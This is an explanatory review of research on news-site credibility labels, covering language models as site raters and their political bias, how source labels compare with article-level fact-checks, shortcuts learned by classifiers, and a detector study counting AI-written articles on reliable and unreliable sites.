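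### Language models as raters

Language models could rate far more sites than human reviewers can. In the current version of their paper, which covers models from 2024, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the domain names of 7,523 sites. They asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1 for each site, or −1 if the site was unfamiliar to the model. The researchers compared the scores with PC1, which they treated as the human expert rating.

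All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On these, the average correlation between two models was 0.79, while the average correlation between a model and the experts was 0.50. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree more with one another than with the experts because they learned from much of the same text. A researcher who took agreement among several models as a sign of accuracy would be too confident.

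Among models from the same company, the larger ones more often declined to rate a site, and the smaller ones more often made obvious errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the home page text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with NewsGuard's labels of reliable or unreliable. The models identified between 85 and 97 percent of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini classified 32 percent of the reliable sites as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent.

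As with a detector, false alarms at this rate would greatly inflate an estimate of prevalence. If 10 percent of sites were unreliable, a model that flagged all of them but also flagged 32 percent of the reliable sites would flag 39 percent of all sites.

The models also had trouble with sites of medium credibility. When Loru and colleagues compared the models' labels with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for 916 of the sites, the models were often more than 90 percent accurate on sites rated low or high. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the medium sites unreliable. This is partly because the models had to call each site reliable or unreliable, and neither label is correct for a medium site.

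In the same study, 50 people without expert training judged Italian news sites after viewing the home page and up to two articles. Their answers had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. This result is compatible with the success of Pennycook and Rand's crowd, because averaging hundreds of ratings cancels out many individual errors, and people in that crowd could also consider how familiar each site was.

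### Political bias in the models' ratings

Yang and Menczer measured bias by subtracting the expert score from the model's score for each site, then comparing the differences between sites with left-leaning and right-leaning audiences, 2,683 in all. Seven of the nine models, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini, significantly favoured left-leaning sites. When told to identify as a Republican, every model favoured right-leaning sites. Telling a model to identify as an independent generally reduced the bias and brought its ratings closer to the experts'.

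Loru and colleagues similarly found that, among the sites NewsGuard rates reliable, the models more often called right-leaning ones unreliable. The researchers suggest that the models have learned to associate some right-wing language with misinformation, because extremist sites also use it, and then apply this association to legitimate conservative outlets.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues offer another explanation for why models' ratings appear to favor the left. In their data, the models' credibility ratings were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans', but so were the experts' ratings. A model could therefore match Democrats just because its ratings agree with the experts'. This can't explain Yang and Menczer's result, because they subtracted the expert score and the models they tested still leaned further left than the experts. If the experts are biased, however, the models' true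 bias could be larger or smaller than measured.

### Scoring models against ratings they have read

A language model can match expert ratings without assessing the sites itself if its training data included those ratings or descriptions based on them. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its reviews online, and NewsGuard licenses its ratings to AI companies, so comparing a model with either rater may test only whether it can recall the ratings. Agreement also can't validate the ratings, because the model's answers may be derived from them.

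Loru and colleagues found signs that language models rate news sites largely using information about the outlets from their training. They tested models with only a site's web address and then with its home page as well, and scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the home page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, so the home page hardly improved its score.

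Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched three models' explanations of their answers for signs of the ratings. GPT-oss-120b named Media Bias/Fact Check or the survey site AllSides in 1.8 percent of its explanations, Llama 3.3 did so in 0.04 percent, and Mixtral never did. They concluded that the training data of two of the three models included the expert ratings. That goes further than the evidence, because a model can name a rating service without having memorised its ratings. The lack of such mentions is also weak evidence that a model was not trained on the ratings. Mixtral had the highest correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual grades for American outlets, at 0.84, though it had the lowest for German ones.

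One way to reduce the problem is to hide which site a model is judging. For *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check and gave them to Llama 3.3 without the sites' names. The model compared each article with evidence from a Google search and classed it as factual, mixed or misleading. In separate steps, it checked for propaganda, political bias and deceptive headlines.

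The program gives recent articles more weight. Articles from the same year as the site's latest one count fully, those from the year before count half, and those from two years before count a third. A site with ten misleading articles from 2024 and ten factual ones from 2026 would get a misleading share of 25 percent instead of 50. A decision tree then turns these shares into a grade. Weighting by date raised the accuracy of the factual grades from 90 to 95 percent.

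Sixty of the sites helped guard against the model rating sites from memory. Thirty had launched after the model's release, and the articles used for the other thirty were all published after it. Llama could not identify any of the 60 sites from their articles. A rival method that relied more on a model's existing knowledge made most of its errors on the 30 new sites, as expected if it was drawing on sites' reputations.

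Hiding the names prevents the model from recalling a site's rating, but it doesn't make the test fully independent. The Google searches may have turned up the same fact-checks that Media Bias/Fact Check had used, and the decision tree learned its rules from Media Bias/Fact Check's grades. The 95 percent accuracy means that the program reproduces those grades well, but finding out whether the grades are right requires checking the sites' articles.

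## Whether a site's label fits its articles

A site that deserves its low rating may still publish mostly accurate stories. *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson and colleagues, 2023) checked several hundred political stories one by one and judged 32 percent of those from unreliable sites and 24 percent of those from reliable sites to be fake.

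### How the coders judged the articles

Park and colleagues took their articles from *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adali, 2019), a collection of articles from 194 outlets. They used NewsGuard's ratings to class each site as reliable or unreliable ("real" or "fake" in their terms) and a BuzzFeed list to class it as left-leaning or right-leaning. They drew 250 articles from each of the four combinations, all published between February 1 and 10, 2018.

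A journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former fact-checker, developed the coding rules and practised on other articles. The students then divided the 1,000 articles between them. They checked each article's claims against existing fact-checks, official documents, recordings of speeches and reports in reputable newspapers, and gave it one of four labels:

- mostly true, if all significant details were accurate and any opinion was clearly presented as opinion
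- a mix of true and false, if at least one major claim was exaggerated, speculative, out of context or otherwise misleading, or if the headline was misleading
- mostly false, if the central claim was false or many claims were inaccurate or lacked essential context
- unverifiable, mainly for pure opinion

Park and colleagues dropped 93 articles that were not about American politics, 104 that were politically neutral and 97 that were unverifiable. Of the 706 articles left, 516 were mostly true, 169 were mixed and 21 were mostly false. They counted the 190 mixed and mostly false articles as fake news.

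The comparison with the site labels also leaves out 44 articles from CNN and NPR, because those outlets were neither left-leaning nor right-leaning. The coders had judged all 44 true.

| Site's label | Articles judged fake | Articles judged true | Total | Share judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 118 | 250 | 368 | 32% |
| Reliable | 72 | 222 | 294 | 24% |
| Total | 190 | 472 | 662 | 29% |

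The site's label matched the coders' judgement for 118 fake and 222 true articles, or 51 percent of the total. Park and colleagues compare this to flipping a coin. Calling every article true would have matched the coders' judgement 71 percent of the time.

Some individual sites fit their labels far worse than others.

| Site | Label | Articles | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer Report | unreliable | 63 | 47 (75%) |
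| Breitbart | unreliable | 80 | 18 (23%) |
| Bipartisan Report | unreliable | 76 | 12 (16%) |
| NewsBusters | reliable | 79 | 32 (41%) |
| Salon | reliable | 76 | 4 (5%) |

The labels fit the articles from the Palmer Report and Salon well. But an article from NewsBusters, a conservative site labeled reliable, was more than twice as likely to be judged fake as one from Bipartisan Report, a liberal site not labeled reliable.

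Park and colleagues conclude that the mismatch was much more pronounced for left-leaning articles. This is true of the totals: the site labels implied 210 fake articles on the left, where coders found 78, and 158 on the right, where they found 112. But on the right, errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The label was wrong for 45 percent of individual articles from left-leaning sites and 52 percent of those from right-leaning sites. Among right-leaning sites, 36 percent of articles from those labeled reliable were fake, slightly more than the 32 percent from those labeled unreliable. On the left, the shares were 12 and 32 percent, so the label was somewhat informative there.

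### Agreement beyond chance

Two sets of labels will match on some articles even if they have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond that. In this sample, 55.6 percent of the articles came from unreliable sites, and the coders judged 28.7 percent to be fake. If the labels and the judgements were unrelated, both would say "fake" for 16.0 percent of the articles (0.556 × 0.287) and both would say "real" for 31.7 percent (0.444 × 0.713). They would therefore agree on 47.6 percent by chance. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the most there could have been:

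kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.514 − 0.476) / (1 − 0.476) = 0.07

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Calling every article true would score 0 despite matching the coders 71 percent of the time, because it doesn't distinguish between articles. The site labels scored only slightly higher, at 0.07.

The same sites' political labels matched the coders' view of an article's leaning 95 percent of the time (a kappa of about 0.91). A site's leaning shows in nearly everything it publishes about politics, while only some of its stories are inaccurate.

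Coders also make mistakes, which lower kappa even if the site labels are right. When Park and colleagues tested their coders on 110 articles, agreement on credibility was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. That is decent but not excellent, and far enough above the kappa of 0.07 that coding errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatch.

### What a different sample might show

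The result comes from ten days of news from 16 sites, and a few of those sites account for much of it. Without the Palmer Report and NewsBusters, the share of fake articles would have been 23 percent at unreliable sites and 19 percent at reliable ones. Other sites, or another month, could have produced a wider gap or none.

The sample also includes little of the accurate reporting that earns sites a reliable label. Most of the outlets are partisan, and Park and colleagues took equal numbers from each group, although people read far more news from mainstream outlets than from sites like Bipartisan Report. Dropping the neutral articles also removed straightforward reporting, which is probably more accurate than partisan commentary. Restoring the 44 articles from CNN and NPR lowers the share of fake articles on reliable sites from 24 to 21 percent. Those 44 are too few to show how accurate such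 outlets are in general. If 5 percent of the outlets' articles were misleading, a sample of 44 would still contain no misleading ones about a tenth of the time.

The definition of fake matters just as much. Of the 190 fake articles, 169 were rated mixed, and an article could get this label for one exaggerated claim or a misleading headline. The other 21, or 3 percent of the 706 articles in the sample, were mostly false. Park and colleagues do not report which sites those 21 came from. If all 21 came from sites labeled unreliable, the site labels would be a poor guide to misleading articles but a useful one to false stories. Lazer and colleagues had fabricated stories in mind when they defined fake news by its publisher, and the sample contains too few of them to test that definition.

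An article's source may also have influenced the coders. Park and colleagues hid the source while the coders judged political leaning, but don't report hiding it for the credibility judgments. If the coders judged familiar outlets more leniently, the true agreement would be even lower than 51 percent.

A more representative sample might change the results. Suppose it had 1,000 articles that people read, 900 from reliable sites and 100 from unreliable ones, and that 4 percent of the articles from reliable sites were fake, while the rate for unreliable sites stayed at 32 percent.

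| Site's label | Articles judged fake | Articles judged true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Reliable | 36 | 864 | 900 |

The labels would now match the coders 90 percent of the time, and kappa would rise to 0.33. An article from an unreliable site would be eight times as likely to be fake as one from a reliable site. But most articles from unreliable sites would still be true. More than half of the fake articles would come from reliable sites, because those sites publish far more of what people read.

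Earlier findings are mixed. Park and colleagues cite a study by Asr and Taboada that also found a limited match between site labels and articles, using 312 articles collected mostly through the fact-checker Snopes. They also cite Sharma, Ferrara and Liu, whose study of tweets found that source labels were highly consistent with labels for individual items. The 51 percent figure is therefore best read as a warning about partisan political sites, not as an estimate for news in general.

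### What classifiers learn from source labels

Researchers also use source labels to train programs to recognise unreliable articles from their text, a practice called distant supervision. Training requires thousands of labelled articles, more than researchers can usually fact-check, and Nørregaard and colleagues add that fact-checks can miss propaganda that misleads without a fabricated claim. Their collection held 713,534 articles. A later edition, *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021), held nearly 1.8 million articles from 519 outlets, with labels from Media Bias/Fact Check alone.

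A program can predict a site's label by recognising the site. Suppose that every article in the Harbour Times ends with the reporter's email address and every article in the Daily Alarm begins with "BREAKING". A program that learned only these two habits would classify every article from both sites correctly, without any information about whether the articles were true. Real house styles are subtler, but programs are good at detecting them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, warn that this shortcut is easiest when a dataset contains only a few publishers.

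Park and colleagues' own program fits this account. An earlier version, trained on source labels, was right 88 percent of the time. A second version, trained on article labels with the same method and text features, was right 75 percent of the time. Even that overstates what the program had learned, because 73 percent of the articles were true, and labeling every article true would have scored almost as well. Park and colleagues give this baseline as 58.9 percent, which does not match their own counts. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the second version had only about 565 articles to learn from. More data might have helped, though it is hard to see how sentence structure and emotional tone could reveal whether a quotation is accurate.

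The change of labels also affected how politically biased the program appeared. It classified 82 percent of left-leaning articles correctly, compared with 66 percent of right-leaning ones. Calling every article true would have been correct for 80 and 64 percent, so most of the gap arose because the coders judged a larger share of right-leaning articles to be fake.

Two larger projects used PC1, the score that Lin and colleagues made by combining several expert ratings. McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025), in *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, labelled 1.4 million articles from 579 sites and trained a program that classified 87 percent of them correctly. McCutcheon, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Binary classification for perceived quality of headlines and links*, reached 90 percent accuracy on 57 million headlines and links from 614 sites.

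Both teams split the sites near the median score of their data, at 0.83 and 0.82. These cutoffs are far above the score of any site most researchers would call misinformation. Fox News (0.53) and MSNBC (0.59) would both fall into the lower class. McElroy and colleagues describe the result as "perceived quality" and note that their method does not check whether articles are accurate.

Neither team reports keeping the sites used for training separate from those used for testing. With 1.4 million articles from 579 sites, a random split leaves an average of about 2,000 training articles from each site and puts other articles from the same sites in the test set. McCutcheon and colleagues take the nearly identical results from five such splits as a sign that one of their programs would also work beyond the test conditions. But each split probably contained the same sites, so the results show only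 that the program performs consistently on sites it was trained on. A headline also contains very little evidence of whether a story is true, so 90 percent accuracy more plausibly comes from recognizing a site's style or usual subjects.

A better test withholds whole sites from training. *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?* (2020) did this and found that programs performed worse on unfamiliar sites. They had the most trouble with unreliable sites, whose writing styles varied widely. Programs trained on reliable American news also did worse than chance on reliable British news, although the British sites deserved the label just as much.

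In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined an extreme case, a popular dataset whose true articles all come from Reuters and whose fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Programs often score above 98 percent on it. Verma found the word "Reuters" in 99.2 percent of the true articles and almost none of the fake ones. The two classes also had no subject tags in common, so the tags alone were enough to separate them perfectly.

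After Verma deleted the subject tags, the agency's name and duplicate articles, the program's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well lowered it only to 0.93. The difference in style was spread across the whole text, so cleaning the data could not remove it. Verma also tested programs trained on this dataset with short claims from a separate collection checked by PolitiFact. Their AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Some of the fall is probably because short claims are very different from news articles, but a program that had learned to recognise falsehood should have kept more of its ability.

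A more capable language model scored higher than the simple program on familiar material, but its score fell more when the topics changed. Verma reasonably concludes that a stronger program may just exploit the shortcut more efficiently.

Large and varied datasets reduce the problem. Verhoeven and colleagues built a benchmark with many publishers and found that publishers were hard to identify from the text, so recognising them cannot fully explain how well programs perform. Unreliable sites may share some features of style. Even then, the program would detect writing that resembles that of low-rated sites, and would miss a false story written in the style of a news agency.

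### Accurate stories that mislead on a large scale

A source label can also fail when a reliable site publishes an accurate story that misleads readers. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated the effect of such stories about COVID-19 vaccines in a May 2024 paper in *Science*. They reasoned that a story's effect depends on how many people see it and how strongly it persuades each of them.

The researchers measured persuasion in randomised experiments, showing thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and asking whether they intended to get vaccinated. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, headlines containing false claims lowered this intention by 1.5 percentage points. But Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, notes that the best predictor of a headline's persuasiveness was how strongly it suggested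 that the vaccine was bad for people's health, and that being false was not enough. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* reports that it made no significant difference whether the headline came from a low-quality or a mainstream site.

Because Allen and colleagues could not run an experiment on every story, they combined ratings from ordinary people with a language-processing program to predict the persuasive effect of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook between January and March 2021. They then multiplied each predicted effect by the link's number of views. For example, a false headline that lowers intentions by 1.5 percentage points among 1 million viewers has the same total effect as 15,000 people changing their minds. A milder headline that lowers them by 0.3 points among 50 million viewers has ten times that effect, equal to 150,000 people.

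MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the COVID-19 vaccine links studied on Facebook received 2.7 billion views, and that stories flagged by fact-checkers accounted for 0.3 percent of them. According to estimates reported by CIDRAP, flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

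The most viewed story was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after being vaccinated and that the authorities were investigating. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but many people on Facebook would have seen only the headline. The story received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. A researcher using source labels would count all those views as exposure to reliable news.

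The 46-fold difference is between flagged and unflagged stories, and the unflagged ones include stories from unreliable sites that fact-checkers never examined. It therefore doesn't measure the difference between reliable and unreliable sites. MIT Sloan reports that sites rated low in credibility received 5.1 percent of the views, or about 138 million, compared with 8.7 million for flagged stories. Source labels would have covered about 16 times as many views as fact-checks did, but they would still have missed the Chicago Tribune story.

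The size of the effect is less certain than the number of views. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do after reading headlines in a survey, where they probably paid more attention than they would while scrolling. Allen and colleagues also had to extrapolate from 130 headlines to thousands of others. But the flagged stories had so few views that even large errors would not change which group had the larger total effect. The two totals would be equal only if the unflagged stories were 46 times less persuasive than estimated.

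Fact-checking each article might also miss such stories, since the Chicago Tribune's facts were correct. Park and colleagues' rules might have caught them, because a misleading headline was enough for an article to be rated mixed. This is a good reason to use their broad definition of fake news, even though it makes reliable sites look worse.

### Mainstream articles shared alongside fake news

Allen and colleagues studied how headlines affect readers. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) examined whether people who share accurate articles use them to support misleading narratives. One of their examples is a Washington Post headline from November 2022, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths", which was true mainly because most people had been vaccinated.

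For example, in an invented population of 1 million people, 18 of the 900,000 vaccinated people die, as do 10 of the 100,000 unvaccinated people. Vaccinated people make up 64 percent of the deaths, yet an unvaccinated person is five times as likely to die. Anyone who wants to argue that vaccines don't work can share the headline and leave out the explanation. The article appeared a year after the period that Goel and colleagues analysed, so it illustrates their idea but is not part of their evidence.

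That evidence comes from tweets posted between May 2018 and November 2021 by Americans whose accounts the researchers had matched to voter records. They kept about 420,000 articles that at least 20 people had shared. They counted a site as fake news only if NewsGuard had found that it regularly published false content, and ignored NewsGuard's other eight criteria. About 24,000 of the articles came from 276 fake news sites.

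The researchers paired each fake news article with each article from a reliable site, counted the people who had shared both, and compared this with the number expected from each article's popularity. Ten people in common indicates a stronger link between two articles if 25 people shared each one than if 250 did. Mainstream articles with at least one link in the top 1 percent formed the co-shared group of about 91,000 articles. Those with no link in the top 5 percent formed a control group of about 51,000 from the same outlets.

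Goel and colleagues then used a program to extract simple statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". They listed more than 27,000 such narratives that recurred in fake news or appeared in claims fact-checkers had found false. Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 for control articles. After they accounted for the political leaning of each article's audience, the odds of containing at least one narrative were 1.24 times as high for co-shared articles as for control articles.

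The difference is modest, and part of it may come from the articles' topics. People who share false stories about vaccines are likely to share other stories about vaccines, which will contain more sentences about what vaccines do. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare articles within the same topic. The program also reads one sentence at a time, so it counts a false claim even if the article refutes it in the next sentence. Goel and colleagues treat the 0.58 in the control group as background noise and don't use either figure to estimate how much mainstream news is misleading.

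In their case studies, they read nine co-shared articles from liberal mainstream outlets that contained narratives about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had headlines that oversimplified the story, and two were old reports on other vaccines that people had revived. The other four had no obvious misleading use. In 2020, people who shared false stories about voter fraud also shared a 2012 New York Times article about faulty postal ballots. Some of their tweets named the newspaper, apparently to borrow its credibility.

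Co-sharing would be a poor sign of support if people often shared articles to attack them. Goel and colleagues checked 100 tweets in which people who had shared several fake news articles linked to a trustworthy site, and only three clearly criticised the article or its publisher. On average, 121 people in the data shared each co-shared mainstream article, compared with 58 for each fake news article.

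### When a source label is good enough

Source labels directly support claims about publishers. Li and Gao say their labels measure "the credibility of the publishing source", and their conclusions about how an algorithm treats low-credibility sources can hold even if some of those sources' posts are true.

The label is a much poorer guide to a single article. On Park and colleagues' figures, a person who called an article false because it came from an unreliable site would be wrong about two times in three. Over many links, the label can still indicate which group of people shares more fake articles. If *p* is the share of links that go to unreliable sites, *u* is the share of those sites' articles that are fake, and *r* is the share of fake articles on reliable sites, then

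share of fake articles = *p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Suppose one group sends 10 percent of its links to unreliable sites and another sends 20 percent. The table uses the rates Park and colleagues found and the rates from the invented sample of 1,000 articles.

| Links to unreliable sites | Fake articles if *u* is 32% and *r* is 24% | Fake articles if *u* is 32% and *r* is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.8% | 6.8% |
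| 20% | 25.6% | 9.6% |

The second group shares more fake articles in both cases, but only slightly more when the two kinds of site have similar rates, even though it shares twice as many unreliable links. A researcher who reports that one group shares twice as much misinformation has assumed that *r* is zero. Checking even a few hundred of the shared articles by hand would give a rough estimate of both rates and of how much the difference in links overstates the difference in fake articles.

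The calculation also assumes that both groups pick similar articles from each kind of site. Goel and colleagues' results suggest they may not, since people who share fake news also favour mainstream articles that fit its narratives. If they don't, *r* is higher for the group that shares more unreliable links, and the true difference between the groups is larger than the calculation implies. Their odds ratio of 1.24 suggests this error is usually small, but it could matter a lot for a subject like vaccines, where one headline can reach 50 million people.

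Source labels suit studies that compare how often reliable and unreliable sites publish AI-written articles, because that comparison is about publishers. Researchers would need other evidence to show that the articles are false. In Park and colleagues' sample, coders judged 68 percent of the articles from unreliable sites to be mostly true.

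## Counting AI-written articles on 3,074 news sites

In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric ran a detector on 15.46 million articles that 3,074 news sites published between January 1, 2022, and May 1, 2023. The average share of articles flagged as AI-written rose from 0.88 to 1.39 percent on reliable sites and from 0.39 to 2.22 percent on unreliable ones. The study covers the eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the five months after. The final version appeared in May 2024, but its figures still describe only those 16 months.

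### How the sites got their labels

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the weights behind its separate ratings for political bias and factual reporting. The bias rating runs from −10 to +10 and depends mostly on the site's views, with its positions on economics and social issues counting for 35 percent each. Balance in news and opinion makes up the rest. The factual rating runs from 0 (best) to 10 and combines failed fact-checks (40 percent), sourcing (25 percent), transparency (25 percent) and one-sidedness (10 percent). These weights date from 2025, but the two ratings were already separate at the time of the study.

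Hanley and Durumeric relied on the political classes to find reliable sites.

- The 1,059 unreliable sites are those in Media Bias/Fact Check's "conspiracy/pseudoscience" class, plus sites that earlier lists call unreliable news, misinformation or disinformation.
- The 2,015 reliable sites are those it places in the political center, center-left or center-right, plus sites that earlier lists call "reliable" or "mainstream".

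The earlier lists were the Iffy Index, the lists in *A Golden Age*, and Szpakowski's Fake News Corpus, which takes its labels from OpenSources. Hanley and colleagues had built the *Golden Age* lists partly from the Iffy Index and OpenSources, so the new study drew some of the same labels from more than one list. The Iffy Index can't have supplied any reliable sites, and *A Golden Age* had only 565, so most of the 2,015 reliable sites were probably labeled based on their politics.

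A moderate site may still be inaccurate or fail to follow the journalistic norms in the definition that the paper quotes. In one of its example calculations, Media Bias/Fact Check gives a bias score of −4.26, which is left-center. In another, it gives a factual score of 5.45, which is "mixed", to a site with four failed fact-checks, weak sourcing and little transparency. A site with both scores would count as reliable in this study. The rule probably works for most local newspapers and broadcasters, which tend to be moderate and reasonably accurate, but it can't be used to identify the exceptions.

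The study labels foxnews.com reliable and breitbart.com unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Fox News (foxnews.com)* now classes Fox News as right-wing and a questionable source with low factual reporting, so it would not qualify as center-right today. An April 2024 copy of Media Bias/Fact Check's Breitbart page rates Breitbart's factual reporting as mixed, one level higher. Sorting the two sites by these grades would not reproduce the study's labels. The reliable label may still suit the Fox News website, because Media Bias/Fact Check bases the low grade largely on the network's opinion programmes and considers its news division generally factual.

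That page listed Breitbart as a questionable source, not a conspiracy site, so its label probably came from one of the earlier lists, and the Iffy Index is a likely candidate. According to Iffy.news, the index switched in October 2022 from grades for factual reporting to an overall credibility rating. Breitbart's credibility rating in April 2024 was low enough to qualify, but its mixed factual grade would have kept it off under the old rule.

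Hanley and Durumeric used a more suitable rule in another paper, *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices*, which studies toxic comments on Reddit. They counted sites with low or very low factual grades as unreliable and sites graded "mostly factual" or better as reliable. Sites with mixed grades fell into neither group. This gave them 1,054 unreliable and 3,754 reliable sites, so grouping sites by accuracy would have left enough of them for the count of AI-written articles.

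### Training the detector

Hanley and Durumeric trained their detector on 33,446 human-written and 52,055 AI-written articles. They took the human-written articles from 2018, when few people had access to a capable language model, and mostly from the sites they later studied.

They started with 33,446 AI-written articles from 19 models. The Turing Benchmark, a public collection of generated news, supplied 1,000 articles from each of 18 models. Another 11,930 came from Grover, a model built to imitate news sites. They generated the last 3,516 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, prompting it each time with the first ten words of a real article.

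The other 18,609 are altered copies, meant to teach the detector to recognise disguised AI text. The researchers made about 10,600 of them by blanking out random five-word stretches until at least a quarter of the words were gone, then having a different model fill the gaps. They used a paraphrasing model to reword the remaining 8,000 or so. They also kept the human-written and AI-written articles similar in length, with medians of 224 and 210 words, so that the detector would not learn to identify AI articles by their shorter length.

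Hanley and Durumeric trained three language models on several mixtures of this data and chose DeBERTa, which had the best average score on six test sets. It gives each article a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be AI-written. Detectors normally flag anything above 0.5, but at that threshold DeBERTa flagged 5.8 percent of 10,000 articles from 2015, which predate modern language models. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to 0.98.

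| Test | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written articles from 2015 | 5.8% | 1% |
| AI-written articles in the six main test sets | about 99% | 97.2% |
| Human-written articles that ChatGPT had rewritten | 82.0% | 63.9% |

The researchers chose the threshold to produce a 1 percent false positive rate on those same articles, so that rate is not an independent result. The rate on the human-written articles in the main test sets was a similar 0.7 percent.

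The recall of 63.9 percent on the ChatGPT test is probably the better guide to the months after ChatGPT's release. Four of the six main test sets contain text from the kinds of model used in training, and the other two contain text from commercial article generators. The researchers made the ChatGPT test by asking ChatGPT to rewrite 1,000 news articles in its own words, which is an easy way for a site to produce copy from other people's reporting.

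### How much the shares rose

The main percentages are averages across sites, so a site with 10 articles a day counts as much as one with 500. In January 2022, the detector flagged 12,984 of 1,213,983 articles, or 1.07 percent. This is higher than the average for either group because sites that published more also tended to have a larger share of flagged articles. By the end of the study, the overall share had risen 66 percent, to 1.78 percent.

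The average share of articles flagged as AI-written rose by 474 percent on unreliable sites and by 57 percent on reliable ones, but the unreliable sites started from a very low share, 0.39 percent in January 2022. The average unreliable site published about 200 eligible articles a month, so at that output the rise is from roughly one flagged article a month to four or five. The shares include false positives, so the detector can't have wrongly flagged an average of more than 0.39 percent of articles on the unreliable sites in January 2022.

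Most unreliable sites had no flagged articles. The number with at least one in a month rose from 110 to 179, or from 10 to 17 percent. Flagged articles averaged 2.22 percent of output across all 1,059 unreliable sites, so they must have made up about 13 percent of output at those 179, compared with under 4 percent at the 110 sites in January 2022. The number of reliable sites with flagged articles rose from 697 to 940, but flagged articles rose only from about 2.5 to 3 percent of those sites' output. Many reliable sites therefore seem to have used AI for a small share of their articles, while a small minority of unreliable sites used it heavily.

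Hanley and Durumeric also grouped sites by popularity, using data from Google's Chrome browser.

| Popularity rank | Reliable sites | Rise in percentage points | Unreliable sites | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 114 | 0.36 | 11 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 448 | 0.26 | 63 | 1.77 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 969 | 0.23 | 195 | 1.38 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 396 | 0.14 | 406 | 1.55 |
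| Below 10 million | 88 | 2.13 | 384 | 3.42 |

The share rose more on unreliable sites in every row, so popularity can't explain the whole difference. It explains some of it, because the least popular sites had the largest increases, and that row contains 36 percent of unreliable sites but only 4 percent of reliable ones. Weighting the rows by their numbers of sites gives an average rise of 2.2 points for unreliable sites and 0.3 for reliable ones. If the reliable sites had the same popularity distribution as the unreliable ones, their average rise would have been about 0.9 points, making the gap almost a third smaller. These estimates are rough because the weighted averages don't quite match the paper's overall rises of 1.85 and 0.51 points, and the 0.9 depends heavily on only 88 sites.

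Some of the highest shares have little to do with ChatGPT. In January 2022, before its release, the detector flagged 42.5 percent of articles on opensecrets.org, which tracks money in American politics, and about 16 percent on the Chinese state sites china.org.cn and globaltimes.cn. By April 2023 the two Chinese sites had the highest shares in the study, at 34.9 and 26.3 percent. The paper's definition of a synthetic article includes the output of "other automated software", so a program may have assembled some of the flagged articles from templates. Formulaic or translated writing by people could also resemble AI text.

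The same uncertainty applies to reliable sites. Hanley and Durumeric note that Bloomberg used automation in nearly a third of its articles in 2019, and that other outlets, including the Associated Press, also used such services. They see the higher starting share on reliable sites as consistent with this practice. As an example, they cite a Reuters report on falling share prices that the detector flagged, but they do not show that a program wrote it.

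### An earlier version with higher figures

In an earlier version of the paper, with data ending on April 1, 2023, Hanley and Durumeric reported shares about ten times as high. The detector flagged 9.4 percent of articles on reliable sites and 3.6 percent on unreliable ones in January 2022. Four Canadian newspapers owned by Postmedia were among the ten sites with the highest shares, at 44 to 61 percent. It is very unlikely that AI wrote half of their articles ten months before ChatGPT came out. Standard text that the newspapers repeated in many articles may have misled the detector.

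For the final version, the researchers removed such boilerplate before running the detector and used the stricter threshold of 0.98. None of the four newspapers remained in the top ten.

In both versions, the share of AI-written articles grew faster on unreliable sites. But in the earlier version, it ended at about 16 percent on unreliable sites and 17 percent on reliable ones, so unreliable sites never overtook reliable ones. The faster growth therefore looks better supported than the finding that unreliable sites ended up with a larger share.

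### What the flagged articles were about

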